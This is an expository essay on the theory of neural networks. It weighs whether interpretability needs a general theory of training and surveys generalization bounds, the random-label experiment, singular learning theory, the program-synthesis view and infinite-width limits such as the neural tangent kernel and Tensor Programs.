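The two XOR networks are the same at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level, since one counts and the other takes a difference. At the level of implementation, both consist of multiplications and additions on a chip. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that we already know practically everything about the implementation of neural networks. We lack knowledge of the other two levels. Simon and colleagues compare their division into physics, biology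 and psychology to Marr's levels, but the match is loose, because all three of Marr's levels concern how a finished machine works, whereas learning mechanics mainly concerns how it came to be that way.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for an explanation in mechanistic interpretability. It has to concern the network itself rather than the larger system around it, refer to real entities inside the network, trace a continuous chain of causes, and make predictions that could turn out false. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activity layer by layer. The explanation "It takes the difference between the inputs" is behaviourally faithful to the counting network on all four cases. But it is not explanatorily faithful, because it implies that both hidden units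 are at zero when both inputs are on, and they are at 2 and 1.

Behaviour alone can sometimes expose such a mistake. With both inputs at 0.5, the counting network outputs 1 and the difference network outputs 0. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends such tests on unusual inputs and criticizes the common view that studying behaviour is separate from studying mechanisms and inferior to it.

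None of the four conditions for a valid explanation mentions other architectures. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) bring in a general theory only when they discuss, in *Evaluating Explanations*, what makes some explanations better than others. Their list of virtues includes simplicity, success on new data, resistance to convenient adjustments, unification, and an appeal to universal principles of neural networks. They find that current methods often neglect the last two, and they recommend looking for such principles. On this view, a general theory would improve our explanations of trained models but is not required for them to be valid.

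### A test on a microprocessor

Methods for studying brains are hard to judge because nobody knows the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied common methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers understand completely, the processor of an early Atari games console. Other researchers had already photographed the chip and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and all their connections. In a simulation, Jonas and Kording could record or disable any part while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

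"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports disabling each transistor in a simulated MOS 6502 chip, one at a time, and checking whether three games still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. The remaining 385 mattered for only one or two of the games. These transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that only some of the games needed, so it would be a mistake to conclude that one of them is specific to Donkey Kong because only that game fails without it.

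Other methods did no better. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of the examples was directly related to brightness. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly found that the chip's registers, its small internal memories, affect the accumulator, which holds intermediate results. For Pitfall, the test missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals, one of which matched the chip's clock and another its switching between reading and writing. Both findings were true but did little to explain how the chip processes information.

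Jonas and Kording could recognize these failures because they knew what a good explanation would look like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and activates the parts that carry it out. One part does arithmetic and contains adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. At each level, an engineer knows how the outputs depend on the inputs.

The study shows that complete data and the freedom to alter anything don't guarantee understanding, but not that the methods must fail on neural networks. Starting a game involves many operations at once, and Jonas and Kording acknowledge that disabling transistors might have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single operation. Interpretability researchers can choose their inputs much more freely.

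Both sides of the dispute about a general theory can use this example. Engineers understand this chip without a theory of all machines, but they rely on concepts such as binary numbers, registers and adders, which apply to thousands of other chips. Jonas and Kording suggest that anyone hoping to find an adder in the wiring would first need a firm grasp of binary numbers. Some general knowledge therefore seems indispensable, but it is knowledge about computation, not about how the chip came to exist. For neural networks, the counterpart might be knowledge of many algorithms to look for, which a theory of gradient descent would not necessarily provide.

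### Finding the real parts

Mechanists want to know a network's parts, but it isn't obvious what the parts are. Mechanists in philosophy offer little help because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, they have mostly avoided giving necessary and sufficient conditions for something to be a mechanism. This leads to an argument that a general theory is necessary. If only a theory of training can determine which features and circuits are real, every explanation in terms of parts depends on that theory. Simon and colleagues don't go that far, but they list a formal definition of features among the problems they expect their theory to solve.

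In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed how serious the problem is. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, then examined every possible circuit in it. Eighty-five circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own. When they interpreted the units of each circuit as logic gates, they found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where changing the activity had exactly the effect the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

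As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though only up to four gates. These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues say the problem of multiple interpretations might disappear in large language models, but they reasonably want to see evidence for that. In a bigger network they trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

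The hand-built XOR network has the same ambiguity. One explanation treats h₁ as a gate that is off at zero and on otherwise, so h₁ computes OR, h₂ computes AND, and XOR is OR without AND. This fits all four cases as well as the counting explanation does. But if h₁ only switched between 0 and 1, the output layer would need a weight of −1 on h₂. The actual weight is −2 because h₁ reaches 2 when both inputs are on. Only the counting explanation accounts for this weight, and we can see this without knowing how the weights arose. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest stricter criteria, under which an explanation must account for all the network's internal states and justify leaving out any component.

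There is also a more basic reason to doubt that training determines the parts. Suppose somebody copies the weights of a trained network into a second machine. The two machines will respond identically to every input and every alteration, so whatever parts produce the behavior in one also produce it in the other, although only one was trained. The history might still matter for what a part represents. Williams and colleagues note that philosophers have debated what makes a representation stand for cats rather than for dogs or cat-shaped things, and that some appeal to the representation's history. Even if those philosophers are right, the relevant history would be that of the particular network, which its training record contains.

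Williams and colleagues question whether there is a single correct set of parts to find. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. Likewise, researchers who break a model's activity down into features get more or fewer depending on the settings of their tools, which many regard as a defect. Williams and colleagues think instead that different ways of dividing up a network may suit different purposes, such as controlling its outputs or detecting deception. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, argue that every model has one ideal explanation, made up of its own internal computations.

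If the pluralists are right, a network has no single true set of parts, so nobody needs a theory of training to identify it. But pluralism doesn't solve the problem that Méloux and colleagues found, because their competing explanations all serve the same purpose and pass the same tests. Researchers need better tests to choose among them. A theory of training might suggest some, but requiring an explanation to account for every internal state doesn't depend on such a theory.

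### Mechanisms in the light of training

The other argument for necessity builds on the comparison between a theory of training and the theory of evolution. The biologist Theodosius Dobzhansky wrote that "nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution". By analogy, the mechanisms in a network would make sense only in the light of the training that formed them. Simon and colleagues make a weaker claim, that mechanisms "may be most naturally understood" in this way.

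Some features of organisms make little sense without their history. In the human eye, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a hole that causes a blind spot. Trained networks may contain similar oddities. An XOR network with more hidden units than it needs might have one unit that stays at zero for every input, or two that cancel each other out. An account of the mechanism would show that these units contribute nothing, but only the history of training could explain why they are there.

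But William Harvey discovered how the heart works without a theory of atoms, and he did so more than two centuries before Darwin, without knowing how hearts came to exist. The explanation of the XOR network likewise describes how the network works without explaining how it came to exist. Dobzhansky's remark is most convincing as a claim about *why* organisms have the parts they do, and a theory of training is similarly important for explaining why networks have theirs.

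Even then, the theory might not have to be general. To explain why one run ended with the counting solution, a researcher could examine its starting weights and follow the updates. Explaining why most runs end that way requires a theory, but it has to cover several architectures only if the question is about several architectures.

### Understanding one machine at a time

One argument against requiring a theory that holds across architectures is that people often understand a particular machine without a theory of all machines. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) retells the biologist Yuri Lazebnik's story about how to understand a radio. An engineer traces the components and draws a circuit diagram, and then understands the radio well enough to reproduce it. A biologist gets a hundred radios, cuts a transistor out of each and listens for strange noises.

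The engineer's task in the story looks easier than the corresponding task for neural networks. Engineers know what resistors and transistors do, and somebody designed the radio so that each part has a job. We also know what every unit in a network does, since it only adds, multiplies and applies a simple function. But a complete diagram of a language model would have billions of connections. Anyone with the weights can reproduce the model perfectly without knowing how it works, so reproduction is too easy a test of understanding.

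The reply still defeats the claim that nobody can understand any trained network without a general theory. Gradient descent could have produced the XOR weights, and our explanation of how they compute XOR would be the same. Taking the weights for granted doesn't make that explanation incomplete, because an explanation can rest on facts that nobody has explained yet. Even Friedman, who thought of understanding as unification, pointed out that physicists explain things by the behaviour of fundamental particles without being able to explain that behaviour.

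A network with two hidden units can't settle the weaker claim that people will not *in practice* understand large models until they have a theory of training. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that it is often unclear whether to attribute a network's behaviour to single units, to interactions between layers, to the training process or to the data. A good theory of training could narrow these possibilities, but it might not be enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if the algorithms in networks that generalize are ones that people can understand, and they present this as a conjecture. Nguyen thinks that there may be no short, comprehensible description of what some networks do. If so, a theory of learning could not provide such a description, though it could perhaps explain why none exists.

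## Generalization bounds and the random-label experiment

*Statistical learning theory*, which goes back to Vladimir Vapnik's work in the late 1960s, covers every neural network architecture. It treats learning as choosing one function from a large set, and the functions may be straight lines, neural networks or anything else. Its theorems are correct, but they explained very little about why deep networks generalize.

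### How a bound works

A model's training error is the share of the training examples it gets wrong. Its test error is the share it gets wrong among new examples from the same source. A *generalization bound* uses the first to limit the second. Without constants and slowly growing factors, a typical bound is

test error ≤ training error + √(complexity / number of examples)

The bound holds with high probability, say 95%, over the random draw of the training examples. The complexity in the bound is that of the whole *model class*, which for a neural network means all the functions it could compute with different weights.

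The class matters because a learner picks a function that did well on the training examples, and when there are many to choose from, the best one may have done well only by chance. Someone who guesses the answers to ten yes-or-no questions has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right, but if 1,000 people guess, the chance of at least one perfect score is about 62%. Theorists usually deal with this by proving that training and test error are close for every function in the class at once, a property called *uniform convergence*.

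The *VC dimension*, one of two measures of complexity that became standard, is named after Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane have a VC dimension of 3. A line can split the three corners of a triangle into two groups in all eight ways, but no set of four points can be split in all 16 ways. For the corners of a square, for example, no line can produce the XOR labelling, which puts each pair of opposite corners in its own group.

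The *Rademacher complexity* measures how well a class can fit coin flips. Give each training input xᵢ a random label σᵢ of +1 or −1, find the function h that agrees best with these labels, and average its score over many rounds of coin flips:

R = average over σ of [ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

If the functions also output +1 or −1, R is 1 for a class that can fit any labels perfectly and close to 0 for a class that can do little better than chance.

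With 50,000 examples and a complexity of 3, the added term is about 0.008, so the training error is an excellent guide to the test error. With a complexity of 1,000,000, the term is √20, or about 4.5. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound is *vacuous*, meaning true but uninformative. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take 100 million examples. Yet networks with millions of weights were doing well after training on far fewer, and many theorists hoped that a better measure of complexity would show that these networks were simple.

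### Networks that memorize noise

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the label of every training picture with a random one and trained standard networks on these labels. Their main dataset was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. They trained two convolutional networks (small versions of Inception and AlexNet) and two fully connected ones, with the same settings they used for the true labels.

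| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

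All four networks learned the random labels almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on new pictures. Training took only slightly longer than with true labels. The networks could also fit pictures made of random pixels. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, the larger Inception V3 network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels.

This ability doesn't require an especially large network. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n examples of d numbers each. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, cropped to 2,352 numbers each, that is 102,352 weights. Every network in the table has more than ten times as many.

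Engineers use several methods, called *regularization*, to discourage memorization. Weight decay penalizes large weights, dropout switches off random units during training, and data augmentation adds altered copies of the pictures, such as random crops. Zhang and colleagues found that networks could still generalize without these methods. When they removed random crops and weight decay, the small Inception network's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%. On ImageNet, removing all three methods lowered Inception V3's accuracy more, from 77.84% to 59.80%, but this was still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Regularization also didn't reliably prevent memorization. Inception V3 learned 91.18% of the random labels with dropout and weight decay, although AlexNet with weight decay failed to learn random labels.

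A complexity measure that ignores the labels cannot give a useful generalization bound here. On random labels, the small Inception network has a training error of 0 and a test error of about 0.9, so a valid bound has to add at least 0.9 to the training error. The VC dimension depends only on the network, and the Rademacher complexity only on the network and the images. Neither changes when the true labels are restored, so the bound still adds at least 0.9, though the test error is now 0.14. *Quick Paper Review* concludes that a theory of generalization has to refer to the function the network is supposed to learn, if not to the data itself.

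Capacity also does not explain the differences between architectures. The four networks have similar numbers of weights and memorize about equally well, yet when trained on true labels, the best classifies 86% of new pictures correctly and the worst 51%. This gap comes mostly from their different inductive biases.

### Bounds that use the trained weights

Theorists next tried bounds that depend on the weights a network reaches in training, for example on how far they moved from their random starting values. The weights might have to move further to memorize noise, so such a bound could distinguish a network that memorizes noise from one that learns real patterns. *The other paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026), a LessWrong post, calls the next result the "final nail in the coffin" for this approach.

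Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits with training sets of different sizes. According to the rates they measured, four times as much data reduces the test error by about 45% but makes the bounds about 2.6 times as large. A bound that gets worse while the network gets better can't explain the improvement. (The bounds behaved better when each training step used a larger batch.)

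They then proved that uniform convergence itself can be the problem. In their simplest example, each input contains a few numbers that indicate its class and many that are random noise. A linear classifier multiplies these numbers by its weights and predicts the class from the sign of the sum. Training multiplies each example by its label, +1 or −1, and adds the result to the weights, so the weights end up containing the noise of the whole training set.

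In an example from the positive class, the informative numbers contribute +4 to the total. If the classifier trained on this example, the noise matches part of the weights and contributes about +32. In a new example, the noise matches no part of the weights and contributes almost zero, so the informative numbers determine the answer, which is correct.

If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example, the noise contributes −32, the total is about −28, and the classifier gets every example wrong. The altered examples are still as typical a sample as the originals, because the noise is as likely to be negative as positive. Uniform convergence requires one guarantee that holds for every classifier training might produce. The guarantee can exclude a small share of samples, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. Each classifier has its own bad sample, and that small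 share can't contain them all. The guarantee therefore has to allow for a gap of nearly 1 between test error and error on the sample, even if it covers only classifiers whose test error is tiny.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same failure in a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to distinguish points on one sphere from points on a slightly larger one. They conjecture that gradient descent generally finds solutions that are simple overall but have tiny irregularities around the training examples. Their proof doesn't show this for ordinary networks, and they leave open whether uniform convergence might work when training includes weight decay.

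*Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?* notes that two later papers avoided the problem by introducing an auxiliary class of functions. Its author is still pessimistic, partly because a bound is a theorem, which no experiment can refute. Experiments can at least check whether a bound ranks networks in the right order. The essay reports that Jiang and others did this for many complexity measures, and that for a number of them, networks with higher complexity tended to generalize better.

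### Wilson's case for older bounds

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Wilson argues that theorists had a suitable kind of bound all along. Before seeing any data, give each function h a weight P(h), so that the weights add up to at most 1. With n examples and a probability of at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √( (log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2n )

The added term now depends on the function that training found rather than on the number of functions in the class. One can choose P to favour functions with short descriptions, so that a function stored in C bits gets a weight of roughly 2⁻ᶜ.

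If a trained network can be compressed to 10,000 bits, then with 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the bound adds about 0.26 to the training error, which is a real guarantee. Storing 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, so for a network that has memorized them the added term exceeds 1. The same formula is therefore informative for the compressed network and vacuous for the one that memorized random labels, as it should be given the random-label experiment. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights, and meaningful bounds for language models with billions.

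Wilson also reproduces the supposed mystery with much simpler models. A polynomial with powers up to x¹⁵⁰ can fit pure noise. If the loss penalizes high powers more than low ones, the same polynomial fits simple data with a simple curve and generalizes well. He calls such a preference a *soft inductive bias* because it favours some solutions without forbidding any. A model that can memorize noise can therefore also generalize from real data, and this is not peculiar to neural networks.

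This explains how a model that can memorize is also able to generalize. It is less helpful on why training finds compressible solutions, because one can evaluate the bound only after training a network and measuring its size. Wilson suggests that compressible solutions take up more of the space of weights as networks grow. He cites an experiment by Chiang and others, who drew weights at random until the loss was low and got networks that generalized about as well as trained ones. But he calls it an open question why larger networks are more strongly biased toward compressible solutions.

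Compressibility also isn't necessary for generalization. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier generalizes well, although its weights are full of noise and can't be compressed much.

Like the older bounds, Wilson's applies regardless of architecture. McAllester (2017), in *Some Generalization Theory*, points out that the closely related *PAC-Bayesian* bounds apply to arbitrary prediction rules. A transformer and a polynomial with the same training error and compressed size get the same guarantee, whatever they compute. Wilson accepts that much about neural networks remains unexplained, including why they are so good at learning useful representations.

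### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory makes the idea about the space of weights precise through its central quantity, the *learning coefficient* λ. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) defines λ using the volume of the region around a solution where the loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum. Apart from slowly varying factors, this volume is proportional to ε^λ. If a network has one weight w and its loss is w², the loss stays below 0.0001 for weights between −0.01 and 0.01, and λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the range is −0.1 to 0.1, ten times as wide, and λ is 1/4. A smaller λ means that the weights can vary more without raising the loss much, and such a solution is simpler in the theory's sense.

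The main theorem concerns the idealized Bayesian learner, which gives every setting of the weights a probability based on how well it fits the data. The *free energy* F of a region of weights is the negative logarithm of the region's total share before normalization, so regions with low free energy are the probable ones. Sumio Watanabe's formula, as *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) presents it, is

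F ≈ nL + λ log n

with some smaller terms omitted. Here n is the number of examples and L is the loss of the best weights in the region.

If two regions have the same loss but one has a λ lower by 1, the formula makes that region n times as probable, or 50,000 times with 50,000 examples. When the losses differ, which region is more probable depends on the amount of data. If a complicated solution has a λ higher by 100 and a loss lower by 0.1, then with 1,000 examples its advantage in the first term is 100 and its disadvantage in the second is about 690, so the simple solution is more probable. With 50,000 examples, the advantage is 5,000 and the disadvantage about 1,080, so the complicated solution is more probable. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses this tradeoff to predict that systems that learn from rewards should move in stages from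 simple, poor strategies to complicated, better ones. This prediction is an advance on the bounds because experiments can refute it.

The theory can also, in principle, treat architecture as a variable. The formula is the same for every network, but λ depends on how the weights produce the function, so the same function can be simple in one architecture and complicated in another. *Patterning* (2026) also connects λ to mechanisms, describing it as determining which algorithm a Bayesian learner favours when several have the same loss, as the two XOR networks do.

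The objection that gradient descent may not behave like a Bayesian learner still applies. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) acknowledges that the evidence for the coefficient's role is significantly stronger in the Bayesian setting. The experiment with randomly drawn weights suggests that volume matters a good deal, but guessing finds good weights only when the problem is small. A large region may also be hard to reach from the usual starting weights.

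Conventional singular learning theory also doesn't cover ReLU networks, as *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* (2023) points out, because the standard proofs need smooth functions and ReLU has a kink at zero. The formula is exact only as n goes to infinity. *Programs as Singularities* (2025), which applies it to a search for computer programs, warns that the omitted terms may play a significant role there and calls λ a starting point.

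### Learning as a search for programs

The most ambitious general account covers both what networks learn and how well they generalize. In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Furman (2026) proposes that training searches for simple programs that explain the data. He doesn't claim the idea as his own and thinks it is common among researchers at the leading AI companies. The theoretical model is *Solomonoff induction*, an ideal method from the 1960s that considers every possible program and gives shorter ones exponentially more weight. No computer can run it exactly, and even the approximations take exponentially long. Furman hypothesizes that gradient descent reaches similar results with far less computation.

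Furman uses "program" to mean a solution made of simple pieces that each depend on only a few inputs. His evidence includes the Inception network, in which a unit that responds to cars receives strong connections from units that respond to wheels, windows and car bodies. The hypothesis also accounts for the random-label results. True labels have a fairly short explanation based on features such as ears and wheels, and training finds something like it. Random labels have no explanation shorter than a list of the answers, so the network learns the list, which doesn't help it classify new pictures.

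Wilson's compression bound gives much the same account, and Furman's version adds a claim about what the short description looks like inside the network. If that were true, a general theory and the study of individual circuits would be about the same object. But Furman concedes that researchers have rarely found clean, complete programs. He attributes this to their tools and compares the researchers to the neuroscientists who tried to understand a microprocessor one transistor at a time. He may be right, but if messy results don't count as evidence against the hypothesis, it is hard to say what evidence would.

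Furman identifies two problems that stand in the way of a precise version. The first is defining what a program is in a network. Programs are discrete, but gradually changing a network's weights can turn one program into another, with no obvious point at which the change happens. Looking only at outputs doesn't help, because a table of sums and a method of addition can give the same answers. He hopes the geometry behind singular learning theory will supply a definition. The second problem is explaining how gradient descent, which only follows the local slope of the loss, could find short programs that no known exhaustive search finds in reasonable time.

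Program length is also a doubtful measure of simplicity. A short program can calculate the billionth digit of π, but only by running for far more steps than a network with a fixed number of layers can carry out in one pass. For such a network, a solution is simple only if it needs few steps as well as few instructions, and how few depends on the architecture.

Furman defends the hypothesis for fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers, so it has to explain why the small Inception network classified 86% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly and the fully connected networks only about half, even though all of them could fit the same training images almost perfectly. Convolution presumably makes the right programs shorter or easier to reach, but nobody can yet work out by how much, because there is no way to measure the length of a program inside a network.

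## Networks of infinite width

For one kind of idealized network, researchers can calculate which functions an architecture favours. They let the *width*, the number of units in each layer, grow without limit while the data, the depth and the number of training steps stay fixed. Nobody can work out how much convolution helps an ordinary network find the right solution.

### Why width simplifies training

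Training starts from random weights, so each unit in a wide network adds up many random terms, and the total follows a normal distribution. Averages over a layer also become predictable. If some quantity varies by about 1 from unit to unit, its average varies between random starts by about 0.1 over 100 units, but by only 0.001 over a million. Theorists can then follow the distribution of the units instead of each unit.

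The size of a sum depends on whether its terms cancel. Ten thousand numbers of size 1 with random signs add up to roughly 100, the square root of their count. If they all have the same sign, they add up to 10,000. Before training, the units' contributions to the output have random signs. Gradient descent then pushes every unit in the direction that lowers the loss, so the *changes* in their contributions mostly have the same sign.

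Quanta Magazine's *A New Link to an Old Model Could Crack the Mystery* recounts that in 1994 Radford Neal showed that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer is a Gaussian process before training. This means that its outputs for any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. Two groups extended this result to deep networks in 2017. The network's behavior during training depends on how it scales its output.

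### Two ways to scale the output

Consider a network with one hidden layer of N units and a single number x as its input. Unit i multiplies x by a weight wᵢ and applies σ, and the output layer multiplies the result by vᵢ. All the weights start as random numbers of size about 1. The output is one of the following:

f(x) = (1/√N) Σ vᵢ σ(wᵢx)
f(x) = (1/N) Σ vᵢ σ(wᵢx)

In the first version, the sum starts at about √N, so the output starts at about 1. The gradient for each wᵢ contains the factor 1/√N, so a step with an ordinary learning rate moves each weight by about 1/√N. These N small changes all push the output the same way, so they change the sum by about N × 1/√N = √N. After multiplication by the factor 1/√N in front, the output changes by about 1 regardless of N, even though the change in each weight shrinks towards zero as N grows.

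In the second version, the gradient contains the factor 1/N. With an ordinary learning rate, the weights and the output would both move by only about 1/N, and an infinitely wide network would learn nothing. The learning rate therefore has to grow in proportion to N. Each weight then moves by about 1, and the N changes, divided by N, again move the output by about 1. For a network with 10,000 units, the rough sizes are:

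| | Scaled by 1/√N | Scaled by 1/N |
|---|---|---|
| Output before training | 1 | 0.01 |
| Learning rate | 1 | 10,000 |
| Change in each weight in one step | 0.01 | 1 |
| Change in the output in one step | 1 | 1 |

A larger learning rate in the first version could move each weight by 1, but it would have to be √N times as large, and the network's output would then jump by about 100 in a single step.

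*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) works through nearly the same example. Theorists call the first regime *lazy* and the second *rich* or *feature-learning*. Feature learning here requires only that the hidden units' responses to a given input change during training by an amount that doesn't vanish as the network gets wider. The new responses need not encode anything a person would recognize.

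### The neural tangent kernel

In the lazy regime, the weights θ stay so close to their starting values θ₀ that a straight-line approximation describes the network throughout training:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The right-hand side is the *linearized network*. It is linear in the weights but can still be a complicated function of x. The gradient ∇f lists how strongly each weight affects the output for x. These lists act as fixed features, and training amounts to linear regression on them. If the loss is ½(f(x) − y)² and gradient descent takes one step on the example x, the output for any other input x′ changes by

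Δf(x′) = −η (f(x) − y) K(x, x′)
K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

K is the *neural tangent kernel*, introduced by Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. It determines how far training on x also changes the answer for x′. For the two-layer network above,

K(x, x′) = (1/N) Σ [ vᵢ² σ′(wᵢx) σ′(wᵢx′) x x′ + σ(wᵢx) σ(wᵢx′) ]

where σ′ is the slope of σ. The first part comes from training the hidden weights wᵢ and the second from training the output weights vᵢ. Since K is an average over N random units, it settles on a fixed value as N grows. For ReLU units whose starting weights have mean 0 and variance 1, that value is simply x times x′ if both inputs have the same sign, and 0 otherwise.

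Suppose this network outputs 0 for the input 1 and should output 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step raises its output for the input 1 by 0.1 and its output for the input 2 by 0.2. The output for −1 does not change. The two parts of K contribute equally, so half of this learning happens in the hidden layer, although no single unit there changes noticeably. Jacot and colleagues point out that the lower layers of deeper networks also learn collectively this way.

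Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved for fully connected networks of infinite width that the kernel K stays constant during training and depends only on the depth, the activation function σ and the spread of the starting weights. After training, the output for x is the starting output plus a weighted sum of the values K(x, xᵢ) over the training examples xᵢ. With squared error, the kernel also splits the task into components, as happens in a deep linear network, but the remaining error in a component of strength k shrinks as e^(−ηkt), where η is the learning rate and t is the training time. A component of strength 10 is learned a hundred times as fast as one of strength 0.1. If the slow components are mostly noise, stopping training early helps.

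This explained several things about lazy networks. The loss of a linearized network is a single bowl, without the many valleys in which gradient descent might get stuck in an ordinary network. If every component has positive strength, training reaches the bottom. The random-label experiment was puzzling because networks could fit random labels and still generalize from true ones, and Jacot and colleagues note that kernel methods can do the same. According to Simon and colleagues, theorists can accurately predict the average test error of linearized networks from the kernel and the structure of the data, whereas a generalization bound only limits that error. Because the architecture determines the kernel, they can also derive a lazy network's inductive bias from its design.

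But practical networks are mostly not lazy. Yang and Hu proved that if an infinitely wide lazy network is pretrained on one task and then trained on another with a new output layer, it does no better than a network that starts from random weights. Modern language models, however, depend on pretraining. In an experiment with word representations, the lazy network placed the names of American cities and states essentially at random, while wide feature-learning networks separated the cities from the states. The lazy regime may still apply later in training, as Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models are close to it during *fine-tuning*, when engineers adapt a pretrained model to a narrower task.

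### Networks that change their features

When each unit moves by a fixed amount, K changes during training, and the linear equations no longer apply. Theorists can still treat the units as a population. Around 2018, several groups showed that in an infinitely wide two-layer network with 1/N scaling, the distribution of the pairs (wᵢ, vᵢ) follows a definite equation. This is called a *mean-field* limit because each unit depends on the others only through their combined effect. Later work extended the idea to deeper networks.

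The two regimes also occur in small networks. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment by Chizat and others in which a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its units' weights grew and gathered around the directions of the three units in the smaller network. When they multiplied the output by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

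Yang and Hu showed that there is no third regime, at least for fully connected networks with certain smooth functions σ and a fixed number of training steps. They considered every way of scaling the layers' outputs, the starting weights and the learning rate by powers of the width. In some cases, training blows up or the network never changes. All the others lead to either lazy training or feature learning in the limit, and none leads to both. The default settings in common software belong to the lazy group, because the learning rate has to shrink in proportion to the width to keep training stable. (Ordinary networks with these settings do learn features, but the effect fades as they get wider.)

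Yang and Hu proposed different settings, the *maximal update parameterization* or μP, under which every layer changes as much as it can without making training unstable. For the two-layer network, μP is equivalent to the 1/N version. They computed the infinite-width limit of μP exactly for two tasks, learning the word representations and recognizing handwritten characters from a few examples. On both tasks, the infinitely wide network performed better than the lazy one and better than finite networks, whose performance came closer to it as they got wider.

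### Tensor Programs

Theorists originally proved limits like these for one architecture at a time. Greg Yang, then at Microsoft Research, developed a general procedure called *Tensor Programs*. The first step is to write the whole computation, including the gradient steps, as a sequence of simple operations, such as multiplying a vector by a matrix or applying a function to vectors entry by entry. The second step is to go through this sequence line by line. As the width grows, the entries of each vector come to behave like independent draws from a single distribution, and the Master Theorem gives the distribution for each new vector in terms of the earlier ones.

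Training is difficult to analyse because gradient descent sends errors backwards through the same random weights that carried activity forwards. Suppose W is a large random matrix with suitably scaled entries. Multiplying a vector x by Wᵀ, the transpose of W, gives something that looks like fresh noise. Multiplying the result by W gives x plus noise, because each entry of x is multiplied by a sum of squared weights, which are never negative and so can't cancel. Yang and Littwin (2021), in *Tensor Programs IIb*, use this example to explain why a calculation that treats W and Wᵀ as unrelated goes wrong once training has begun.

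Yang (2020) proved in *Tensor Programs II* that the kernel of a randomly initialized network converges to a fixed value as its width grows, for any architecture built from a list of standard parts, including fully connected, recurrent, convolutional and attention layers. Yang and Littwin then proved that the kernel stays fixed during training. *Tensor Programs IVb* (Yang and Littwin, 2023) gives the feature-learning limit for the same broad class of architectures. It also covers optimizers such as Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step for each weight and is standard for language models.

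The Tensor Programs papers describe their infinite-width results as holding for all natural architectures, "past and future". This is partly true by definition, because an architecture counts as natural if it can be written as a Tensor Program. The definition is broad, but the lists of covered components published in 2020 and 2021 predate Mamba. Researchers have to check whether a new design fits the definition, and the theorems don't apply if it doesn't.

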